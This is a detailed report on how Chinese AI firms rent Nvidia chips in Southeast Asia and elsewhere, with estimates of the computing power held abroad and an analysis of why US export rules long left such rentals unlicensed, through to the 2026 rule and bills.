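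The late-November listings came about two weeks after the suspension of the subsidiaries rule was due to end. Six of the seven companies are affiliated with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Investigators opened their inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews, so the review cannot have started it. The review may have added evidence, but no public account connects the two.

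Of these outcomes, only a new rule could make ordinary rentals subject to licensing, and the administration was soon preparing one. The Information reported this in late August, less than three weeks after Bloomberg's story, in *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the result in November 2026 as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

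The rule has one part on smuggling and one on remote access, much like the reported review. To reduce smuggling, it requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. BIS chose the five countries because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule revives the idea of the shelved draft on Malaysia and Thailand and extends it to three more countries. A list of countries with black markets would have helped BIS choose them.

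The remote-access part instead restricts chip shipments to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, whichever country the data center is in. BIS did not need a list of countries to define that restriction, although knowing where Chinese companies rented chips would have helped it estimate how many data centers the rule would affect.

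## How a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in another country

### From the purchase order to the finished model

In a lawful rental, the Chinese customer uses the chips but does not own them. The company that buys them is usually a cloud operator with no Chinese parent company, in a country where it can buy the chips without a US license and resell access to them, as TechSpot explains.

Many of these operators are neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. They order complete servers from a manufacturer that builds them around Nvidia's products. Aivres, a California company, has been a major supplier to Southeast Asia. The Chinese server maker Inspur reportedly held a 33% stake in it in 2025. Inspur has been on the Entity List since 2023, but Aivres was not on it and could buy Nvidia's chips as an American company. According to Asia Times, the New York Times found from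 thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was Blackwell computers, and the final customers included ByteDance and Alibaba.

The operator then needs a building with enough power and cooling, usually one that someone else owns. Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud, had its largest site in the facilities of Bridge Data Centres, a Bain Capital company. After the US government began investigating Megaspeed, Bridge dropped it as a customer, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). The landlord may therefore own none of the chips and have no contract with the Chinese company that uses them.

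The Chinese company signs a contract with the operator, often through a subsidiary in Singapore. Its engineers can then log in from China, install their software and copy their training data to the data center's storage. An ordinary business connection is fast enough for text. At roughly four bytes per token, the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 would fill about 62 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in just under six days.

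Video takes up far more space, and moving it by plane can be quicker. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data for training AI models on Nvidia chips there, the Wall Street Journal reported. Malaysia's government said it was checking the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025).

The results the chips exchange during training stay inside the data center. The engineers in China receive progress reports and send corrections. When training ends, they can download the weights, which would take about three hours on the same connection for a model the size of Kimi K3 (1.4 terabytes). They can also leave the weights there and serve users from the rented chips.

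ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates the number of chips available to Chinese companies, doubts that they can use rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending signals over a distance. Latency would be a serious problem for a company that combined chips in Malaysia and China in one training run, but it matters much less if all the chips are in the same data center. A reader commenting on the article thought China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle.

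### Hourly rental, long leases and purchases

A customer with a small job can open an account, choose a machine, and rent it by the hour. A comparison in Downing (2026), *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, suggests that an H100 usually rented for about $2.80 an hour in the fall of 2026. Hourly rental works for experiments or for adapting a finished model, but few providers have thousands of connected chips free at a week's notice.

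A company that trains large models is more likely to lease a whole cluster for years. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity under five- to seven-year contracts. The operator may order the hardware only after a customer commits. Megaspeed seems to work this way. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *MegaSpeed*, a review by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that they could not get access to any of Megaspeed's cloud services for testing.

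The Chinese company could also have a foreign subsidiary buy the chips, which would give it complete control of the hardware. But since 2023 such a purchase has required a US license, which BIS would probably refuse.

A Chinese company that owns a data center may not own the chips in it, because it can rent the servers. Chinese internet companies have been building data centers in Southeast Asia for about two years, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times count of 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with some Chinese ownership or with Chinese customers built at least 29 of them, a figure that combines two groups the export rules treated very differently.

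### Alibaba and Megaspeed

Alibaba's arrangement with Megaspeed has the most public documents. Alibaba accesses Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia through a Singapore shell company, according to The Next Web, which cites documents Bloomberg reviewed. A Cayman Islands entity controls the shell, and Alibaba ultimately owns that entity.

The shell is probably Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Reuters has identified as an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and a large customer of Megaspeed. Apex was set up in July 2023 and is registered at a building that Alibaba leases with its shopping company Lazada (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*).

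On December 1, 2026, Reuters described internal Megaspeed records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. That total includes deposits, loans and overlapping deals, so it does not measure Megaspeed's revenue. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carried the main story, with the headline figure in Singapore dollars.

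Some of the entries fit together closely. In July 2025 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 249 GB300 "computing modules" from Aivres for $804 million, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). A $1.1 billion agreement with Apex called for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity by February 28, 2026. (A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second.) A full GB300 rack performs about 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed, and:

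44,820 ÷ 180 = 249

So the "modules" are almost certainly full racks of 72 chips, and the agreement let Alibaba's subsidiary use all 249, or 17,928 GB300s. The pattern was the same for an older generation of chips. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers for $547 million, and Apex signed a $445 million agreement for 2,248 modules. Megaspeed was apparently buying hardware to fill Alibaba's orders.

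Alibaba also seems to have paid for much of the hardware in advance. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, though AsiaOne calls the second an order. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system. Megaspeed paid about $3.8 million per GB300 rack in its July order, including $136 million of additional components across the order. If the systems were similar racks, the deposits would have covered most of the hardware's cost.

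Culper Research, an American short seller, had alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's purchases through Apex. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so its allegation calls for caution, but the deposits support it. So does a contract from June 18, 2024, in which Speedmatrix pledged equipment to Apex. Cheong and Liang explain that the pledge gave Apex security over the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations, and that it was still in force in November 2026. Lenders often ask for this protection. Megaspeed legally owned the chips, but Alibaba had apparently provided much of the money and had a claim on at least some of the equipment.

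None of this shows how Alibaba used the chips. Reuters could not determine which deals Megaspeed fulfilled, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the US licenses that some deals may have needed. The records do not include the names of end users or evidence that hardware reached China.

Nanos and colleagues name Alibaba as Megaspeed's primary customer. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites a report that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centers to get access to Nvidia chips, but it does not name Megaspeed as the provider. In November 2026, BIS put Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, on the Entity List along with Megaspeed and its affiliates. Alibaba disputes the listing and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

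Megaspeed also operated in Thailand, where its local unit agreed to buy $22 million of components for 85 racks of GB200 servers, an earlier Blackwell product. The servers were due to be installed in a Bangkok data center in April 2025. At 72 chips per rack, that would be about 6,100 chips. No published evidence connects these chips to Moonshot's alleged use of GB300s in Thailand.

### ByteDance, Tencent and others

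ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents chips in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud, a company founded in late 2023. Aolani has leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, which follows a Wall Street Journal report. Aolani planned to add about $2.5 billion of Blackwell hardware from Aivres for ByteDance. Its spokesperson said it was operating only about $100 million of hardware at the time, according to W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). A company of that size would struggle to finance the expansion without a customer's commitment or large outside investors. Registry documents support the Journal's description of Aolani's Cayman Islands holding structure, but the figures for the new chips come from unnamed sources.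 Nvidia said it had no objections to the deal.

ByteDance also rents chips in Norway, and the evidence is a company filing. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the British neocloud Nscale rented the chips to Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not mention ByteDance in its filings for a US stock listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. *Tiktok-eier utnytter smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge* (Seglsten, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the chips are in the village of Glomfjord.

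Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, reportedly made the largest deal, with the American company Oracle. It covers several data centers in Southeast Asia, according to Patrizio's *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (2026). The Financial Times got the story from people familiar with the deal, according to ServerNews' *Tencent арендовала 100 тыс. чипов у Oracle чтобы ускорить развитие своих ИИ-систем* (2026). Tencent was to pay an estimated 30% in advance and use the chips to train its next models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026).

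Neither company has said which chips these are. The price works out to $1.60 per chip per hour, which is 43% below the standard rate for an H100, according to Downing. Blackwell chips normally cost more than H100s, so either many of the chips are older or Tencent got a very large discount.

Tencent also plans to rent from Nscale in Indonesia. Nscale's leases to Chinese companies total about $3 billion, according to the Financial Times' sources, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) says the deals are at different stages, so some of this capacity may never become available, especially under the new US rule.

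Smaller companies rent too. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used a data center in Indonesia to train AI systems for finance and science, Tan writes, citing the Wall Street Journal. These are the main reported arrangements:

| Customer | Provider and place | Chips | Reported value | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Megaspeed, Malaysia | 17,928 GB300s (calculated from 249 racks) | $1.1 billion | Internal records |
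| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s, planned in March 2026 | $2.5 billion for the hardware | Unnamed sources |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | More than 2,000 B200s | 73% of Nscale's 2025 revenue | Company filing |
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type undisclosed | $7 billion over five years | Unnamed sources |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300s, planned | Part of about $3 billion | Unnamed sources |
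| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | $1.2 billion | Tan's account of a December 2025 deal |
| INF Tech | A data center in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | Not reported | Wall Street Journal report |

### How much of China's computing power is abroad

The best available estimates suggest that somewhat more than a third of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies is in other countries. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. A B200 or GB300 counts as about 2.5.

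ChinaTalk estimated the supply from each source separately:

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | more than 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

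The figure for rented chips is the median result of a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gave each known or reported project a range of possible sizes, added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, and had a computer draw values from these ranges many times. The largest uncertainty about any one project was the size of a cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. The multiplier is necessarily a guess, and ChinaTalk calls the whole estimate of remote access "the mother of all uncertainties".

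ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, based on how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. Corvino also arrived at about 2.8 million, without having seen the first result. The agreement provides some support for the total, but Corvino concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. It provides weaker support for the rented share, because you can't tell where a company's chips are from how much computing power it needs.

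King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put lower and upper bounds on this amount. The lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which left 16 million, and then what American AI labs use, which left 11 million. Further deductions brought the figure to about 9 million, which is all the capacity anyone could rent commercially. Chinese companies do not rent all of it, and King thinks the true number is probably near the lower bound.

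King estimates that even the lower bound would add more than 60% to the computing power that Chinese companies have at home, which would put about 38% of the total abroad. ChinaTalk's figures give 36%. The two shares are close partly by chance, since King's estimates are lower than ChinaTalk's for both rented chips and chips in China.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about 200,000 more than ChinaTalk's. Using that figure would lower the share abroad only slightly, to about 34%. Many comparisons of American and Chinese computing power leave out the rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, for example, counts chips by owner, so a GB300 that Alibaba leases from Megaspeed does not count as Chinese.

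The reported deals are large enough to make these estimates believable but do not confirm them. The arrangements with Aolani, Nscale, Oracle, INF Tech and the Japanese provider total between 250,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which chips Tencent gets from Oracle. The H100, H200 and GB300 orders in the Megaspeed records add almost 100,000 if each H100 or H200 server has the usual eight chips. The 1,055 systems for which Apex's deposits are on record would add another 190,000 if they are full racks and Megaspeed delivered them. Together, the deals come to at most about 690,000, close to King's lower bound, including chips that may not have been installed. ChinaTalk's higher median depends on projects with less public detail and on the allowance for undiscovered ones.

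Both estimates also date from May 2026 or earlier, before the reports of the Oracle and Nscale deals with Tencent, so the amount under contract has probably grown since.

### An illustration: one training run

The following example is hypothetical. It shows how many rented GB300s a company would need for a training run of about 10^25 operations, and what they would cost. A common rule of thumb is:

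operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The example makes these assumptions:

- The model has 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3, and trains on 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Kimi K2. Then 6 × 104 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 10^25. This is not an estimate of what Moonshot used for K3.
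- The company trains with 8-bit numbers, for which a GB300's peak speed is 5,000 trillion operations per second.
- The chips achieve 30% of that speed on average, because they spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. That leaves 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second.
- A GB300 costs between $4 and $7 an hour. The higher price is the H100's $2.80 multiplied by 2.5 for the GB300's greater speed. The lower price applies the 43% discount from the Tencent deal.

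The work needed is then:

10^25 ÷ (1.5 × 10^15) ≈ 6.7 billion chip-seconds, or about 1.85 million chip-hours

With 36 racks, or 2,592 chips, the run would take 30 days. The rent would be between $7.4 million and $13 million.

The utilization rate is the least certain of these numbers. At 20%, the same run would take 45 days and cost $11 million to $19 million. The calculation covers only the final, successful run, but developers also use a great deal of computing power on experiments, failed runs and later reinforcement learning. They can seldom lease 36 racks for just one month, and a year's lease at the lower price would cost about $91 million.

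Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to fine-tune frontier models but "orders of magnitude fewer" than it would need to train new ones, which may be right for the largest American models. On the assumptions above, though, 2,300 GB300s could finish a 10^25 run in about 34 days. Tencent's planned 6,000 in Indonesia could do it in 13 days, and the 249 racks in the Megaspeed records in a little over four days. Three racks would take almost a year.

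## Why renting chips was not treated as an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, BIS can regulate the export, reexport and in-country transfer of "items", which means goods, software and technology. "Technology" means information for making or using a product, such as blueprints and manuals, so emailing a file can be an export. Computing power is not an item, and BIS long regarded chip rental as a service that gives the customer the results of the chip's calculations.

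### The advisory opinions

BIS adopted this position in an advisory opinion, which is its written answer to a company that asks how the rules apply to its business. In October 2008, a company asked about grid and cloud computing, in which customers store data or run programs on someone else's machines. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider also sent controlled software or unpublished instructions for using the service to the customer, only the software or instructions would count as an export.

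BIS added that the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, since the service was outside the regulations. It also said the provider was not the exporter of its customers' results. The customer got the main benefit of sending the results abroad, so the customer would normally be responsible. But the EAR define an exporter as someone in the United States, so BIS had in effect found that no one was the exporter when results left an American server for a customer abroad. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) called the logic "a bit at odds" with the normal concept of exporting.

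BIS returned to the subject twice. A January 2011 opinion, listed as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", dealt with a cloud provider's foreign employees, who might see a customer's controlled technology while maintaining the system. BIS again reasoned that the provider was not the exporter. *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the 2009 reasoning to software that foreign customers use on an American server without downloading it. Some of it was encryption software that needed a license before it could go to certain foreign governments, but BIS saw no basis for requiring one if the software stayed on the server. DeButts (2014), in a law firm's summary, wrote that this opinion completed the guidance on how cloud providers could legally serve customers abroad.

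These letters are fairly weak legal support for a multibillion-dollar trade in AI computing. BIS warned in the 2009 letter that any deviation from the facts described might lead to different obligations. The company had described a system that moved work automatically among many machines, so nobody could tell which customer was using which machine, unlike a long lease of 249 racks to one customer. Still, BIS did not withdraw the opinions, and lawyers kept applying them. Before November 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the hardware would have required a license.

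### A server in Bangkok

Suppose that in July 2026 a Thai company buys a rack of GB300s and rents it to a company in Beijing.

When a Thai company buys a rack of Nvidia chips and has it shipped from Taiwan to Bangkok, the shipment is a reexport under the Export Administration Regulations, but the buyer needs no license if it has no Chinese parent. A Beijing company renting the chips then logs in and copies its own software and training data to the rack. These go from China to Thailand, so no American item goes to China. The training runs on the chips in Bangkok, and the Thai company keeps possession of them. Finally, the Beijing company downloads the trained model's weights. The weights are its own product, and the Bureau of Industry and Security was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the weights of some advanced models.

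The best argument against this reading concerns in-country transfers. The EAR define these as a change in end use or end user within a foreign country, so an item can be transferred without moving. If the Thai company first uses the rack itself and later rents it to the Beijing company, the user has changed in the everyday sense. But the EAR define the end user as the person who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, and the Beijing company does not receive the rack. On the usual reading, the Thai company remains the end user and uses the rack to sell computing power.

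That reading looks weakest for a long, exclusive lease in which the customer chooses the hardware, pays for much of it in advance and installs all the software. If the customer's staff also ran the hardware and controlled who could enter the room, BIS would have a good case that the customer had received the machines.

Under the usual reading of the rules, even a company on the Entity List could rent chips, because a listing restricts only the items that others may send to it. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought access to restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

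Tan writes that Chinese companies could also legally rent computing power from data centers inside the United States, where BIS has less control over the hardware than it does abroad. Selling a chip to a company that operates in the United States is not an export, even if that company has a foreign parent. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third countries because the US government can more easily collect intelligence on what they do in American data centers.

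### Controls on supercomputers, military uses and American support

Some Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls depend on what an item is for, and a few of them came close to covering the Bangkok rack. In October 2022, BIS issued a rule requiring a license for chips and computer parts going into a supercomputer in China, including many parts that otherwise needed none. It cited China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The EAR defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, which is about the size of a room 20 meters square and 3 meters high. By Nvidia's ratings, about 1,500 H100s in that space would meet the definition, so a large AI cluster usually counts as a supercomputer.

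In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended this control to supercomputers in Macau and the other D:5 countries. But the control still depended on where the machine was located, so it did not cover a cluster in Bangkok even if all its users were in Beijing.

Other rules require a license for an item when the sender knows it is meant for Chinese military intelligence, even if the item is otherwise unrestricted. They could apply to servers in Thailand if the supplier knows that a Chinese intelligence service will take them over. They are of little use against a commercial developer that rents servers to train a chatbot, unless the supplier knows of an intelligence connection.

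Section 744.6 of the EAR is different because it can apply even when no item moves. It restricts what "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, may do to help certain foreign weapons programs. In the 2009 opinion, BIS wrote that this section applied to cloud providers although the rest of the regulations did not. An American provider needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist missile development in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" included awareness that this was highly probable, so a provider could not safely ignore obvious signs, but BIS did not require it to look for them.

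BIS later expanded the activities restricted under section 744.6 to include support for foreign military intelligence and for advanced chipmaking in China, but not ordinary AI training. Oracle, as an American company, must follow the section wherever its data centers are, but the section did not restrict leasing chips to Tencent for commercial models. It did not apply to a Thai company with Thai staff.

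### The 2024 proposal for customer checks

In its October 2023 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expressed concern that Chinese customers might undermine its controls by renting chips through cloud services, and it asked the public how it should respond.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. The companies would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department based the proposal on emergency powers instead of export law, so it did not need to show that anything was being exported.

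Under the proposal, the government would have learned which Chinese companies were renting from Oracle or Amazon, and roughly what the largest ones were doing. The rentals would not have required a license, although the department could have restricted particular customers or countries because of malicious hacking. The proposal also would have left out much of the market in Southeast Asia. A Malaysian company that owned its chips and sold the capacity itself, such as Megaspeed's local subsidiary, would not have had to check its customers. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule.

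### The guidance of May 2025

On May 13, 2025, the day BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it published a policy statement on chips used for AI training, which it called "an update to previous advisory opinions" (BIS, 2025). BIS had determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in China and other D:5 countries.

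BIS described three situations in which someone might need a license:

- A supplier sends chips to a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company with its headquarters in a D:5 country.
- A cloud provider that already has the chips starts using them for such a customer.
- A US person supports the training, for example by working on the servers.

In all three situations, a license was necessary only when the person knew that the AI model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to CM Trade Law, a law firm's blog. Wiley reads the statement the same way in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. This condition limits a statement that otherwise seems to cover the Bangkok rack. BIS was even prepared to treat a new use of chips already in a data center as an in-country transfer, which goes further than the 2009 opinion.

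The statement's effect therefore depended on what BIS would count as knowledge. The law firm Reed Smith, in *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, advised companies to investigate more thoroughly and to avoid "self-blinding", or deliberately not finding out. Another firm, Hughes Hubbard, predicted in *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* that BIS would bring cases against companies that had been aware that a forbidden use was highly probable. It also quoted BIS guidance that large data centers deserved extra scrutiny because they could give companies from countries of concern access to many chips at once.

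A cloud provider renting to a Chinese defense laboratory would have had good reason to worry about enforcement, but the risk was much smaller for one renting to Moonshot. An enforcement lawyer could argue that Chinese military intelligence would very probably use any good Chinese model, particularly one that anyone can download, but the same argument would apply to nearly every capable open-weight model, including American ones. It would also turn a rule about weapons and spying into a general ban on training for Chinese customers. BIS could have written such a ban, but it kept the end-use condition, and most commercial rentals continued to need no license.

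### The guidance of May 31, 2026

A year later, on May 31, 2026, BIS issued another clarification, this time about purchases. BIS confirmed that suppliers needed a license to send advanced chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company, and maintained that they had needed one since 2023.

One could object that no enforceable rule covered such sales in the year before the guidance, because the Diffusion Rule had replaced the 2023 text and BIS had promised not to enforce the new rule.

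BIS has the stronger argument. The Diffusion Rule was stricter than the 2023 rule, and nothing in the decision to drop the stricter rule suggested that the administration also wanted to let Chinese subsidiaries buy Blackwells.

Rentals were unaffected whichever side was right, because the license requirement depends on who receives the chips. If Alibaba's subsidiary Apex had ordered the 249 racks of GB300s itself, the supplier would clearly have needed a license. Because Megaspeed ordered them, the test applied to Megaspeed's owners, and Alibaba's ownership of Apex did not matter. The guidance may have made leasing more attractive to Chinese companies by removing any doubt about whether they could buy the chips themselves.

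### Did BIS need a new law?

Senator McCormick said BIS had no authority to require a license for such rentals, and the House sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act took much the same view. Tan disagrees, at least about data centers abroad, and argues that BIS could restrict what they do with American chips by putting conditions on the licenses under which they receive them.

The two sides are partly talking about different powers. The 2018 Act lets BIS control the movement of items and US persons' activities related to certain weapons and to foreign military intelligence. A Thai company's sale of computing time to a Beijing customer involves neither, so McCormick is probably right that BIS could not license the rental itself. But BIS can decide which chip shipments need a license, and it can set conditions in that license on who may use the chips afterward.

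BIS had restricted remote access to exported computers before, as its 2009 opinion shows. At the time, License Exception APP let companies ship certain computers without individual licenses, as long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not gain access to them, "either physically or computationally". The company asked whether this restriction applied to such computers when it connected them to a cloud. BIS answered that it did, even if the computers were used to provide a service not subject to the EAR. BIS made an exception for clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using, which is not the case when a rack is leased to a single customer.

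In a more recent example, the January 2026 rule on H200s, BIS made case-by-case review of applications to export the chips to China depend partly on the buyer's procedures for keeping out unauthorized remote users. BIS could presumably require the same procedures of a data center outside China, such as one in Bangkok.

In practice, BIS could attach conditions only to a license. In the summer of 2026, a Thai-owned data center did not need a license for GB300s, so BIS would first have had to require one. Commerce had shelved both of its drafts of such a requirement. Conditions on new shipments would also not cover chips already installed across Southeast Asia or data centers in the United States. McCormick's argument for a statute is much stronger in those two cases.

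Courts had done little to settle the dispute, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the law under which companies normally challenge federal regulations, and BIS had not tried to impose a general restriction on rentals for anyone to challenge. Tan suggests that officials held back because they did not consider remote access an imminent threat. In November 2026 BIS acted under its existing authority by regulating shipments to the data centers.

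### The Remote Access Security Act

The bill would give BIS direct power over the rental. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current version in April 2025, after an earlier one had passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. In the text that the House passed, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, "remote access" has these elements:

- A foreign person gets access to an item under US jurisdiction, and does so purposefully, knowingly, recklessly or negligently.
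- The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's location.
- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The bill then adds remote access to the 2018 Act's list of things BIS may control, next to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could require licenses for remote access and punish violations. The penalty provisions mention both providing and obtaining access, so they would cover the Thai company as well as its customer in Beijing. Prosecutors would still have to prove the same state of mind as before to get a criminal conviction.

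The bill would let BIS regulate access to chips wherever they are, including a rack in Texas or one that arrived in Bangkok years before the law. Rentals would be restricted only after BIS wrote regulations, which a future administration could decline to do. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk it wanted to address, how the regulations would address it, and how they would affect the US economy, but it would not need the committees' approval.

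The definition is also very broad. It covers any "foreign person" and any item under US jurisdiction, not just AI chips. The only limit is that the Secretary must find a serious risk. During the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner said the definition covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau, but the text before members listed no countries. He was right about the central case, since Commerce could require a license if a Chinese firm wanted to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data center.

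Tan reports that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of giving Washington such broad authority over a cross-border business. No one raised these concerns on the House floor on January 12, 2026, where every speaker supported the bill. Lawler called remote access "a major loophole", and Huizenga argued that anyone who can't buy a technology shouldn't be able to rent it. Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, made the narrower claim that existing law did not "explicitly" cover remote access, which is compatible with Tan's argument about license conditions. He also blamed President Trump for dropping the Diffusion Rule without replacing it.

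The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill 51 to 0. The full House passed it 369 to 22, according to the legislative tracker The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had McCormick's companion bill, introduced on December 17, 2025, according to another tracker, wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. Supporters were still campaigning for both bills that summer. On June 25, the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed them in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which called the lack of controls on remote access a dangerous loophole.

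### The annual defense bill

While the two bills were in committee, supporters turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June 2026 Lawler proposed, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), adding the whole Remote Access Security Act to the House version.

In the Senate, other chip bills were ahead of it. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news item that the Indiana Republican reposted in July, a package of amendments to the Senate version was to include three of them:

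- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months and let Congress block licenses for others.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track the location of advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

The item did not mention the Remote Access Security Act, and the three bills would have done little about rentals. For example, a tracker on the Bangkok rack would correctly show that it was in Bangkok. One provision of the AI Overwatch Act does address remote access. Before licensing less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify that the exports would not give unauthorized parties remote access (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). That requirement concerns chips that need a license, and the Bangkok rack did not need one.

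By December the package apparently also covered remote access. On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the three bills needed to join the defense bill. Faisal adds that the legislation also targets Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centers, in language that McCormick supports. A few days later Banks said that McCormick's export control legislation was "baked into that bill as well", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

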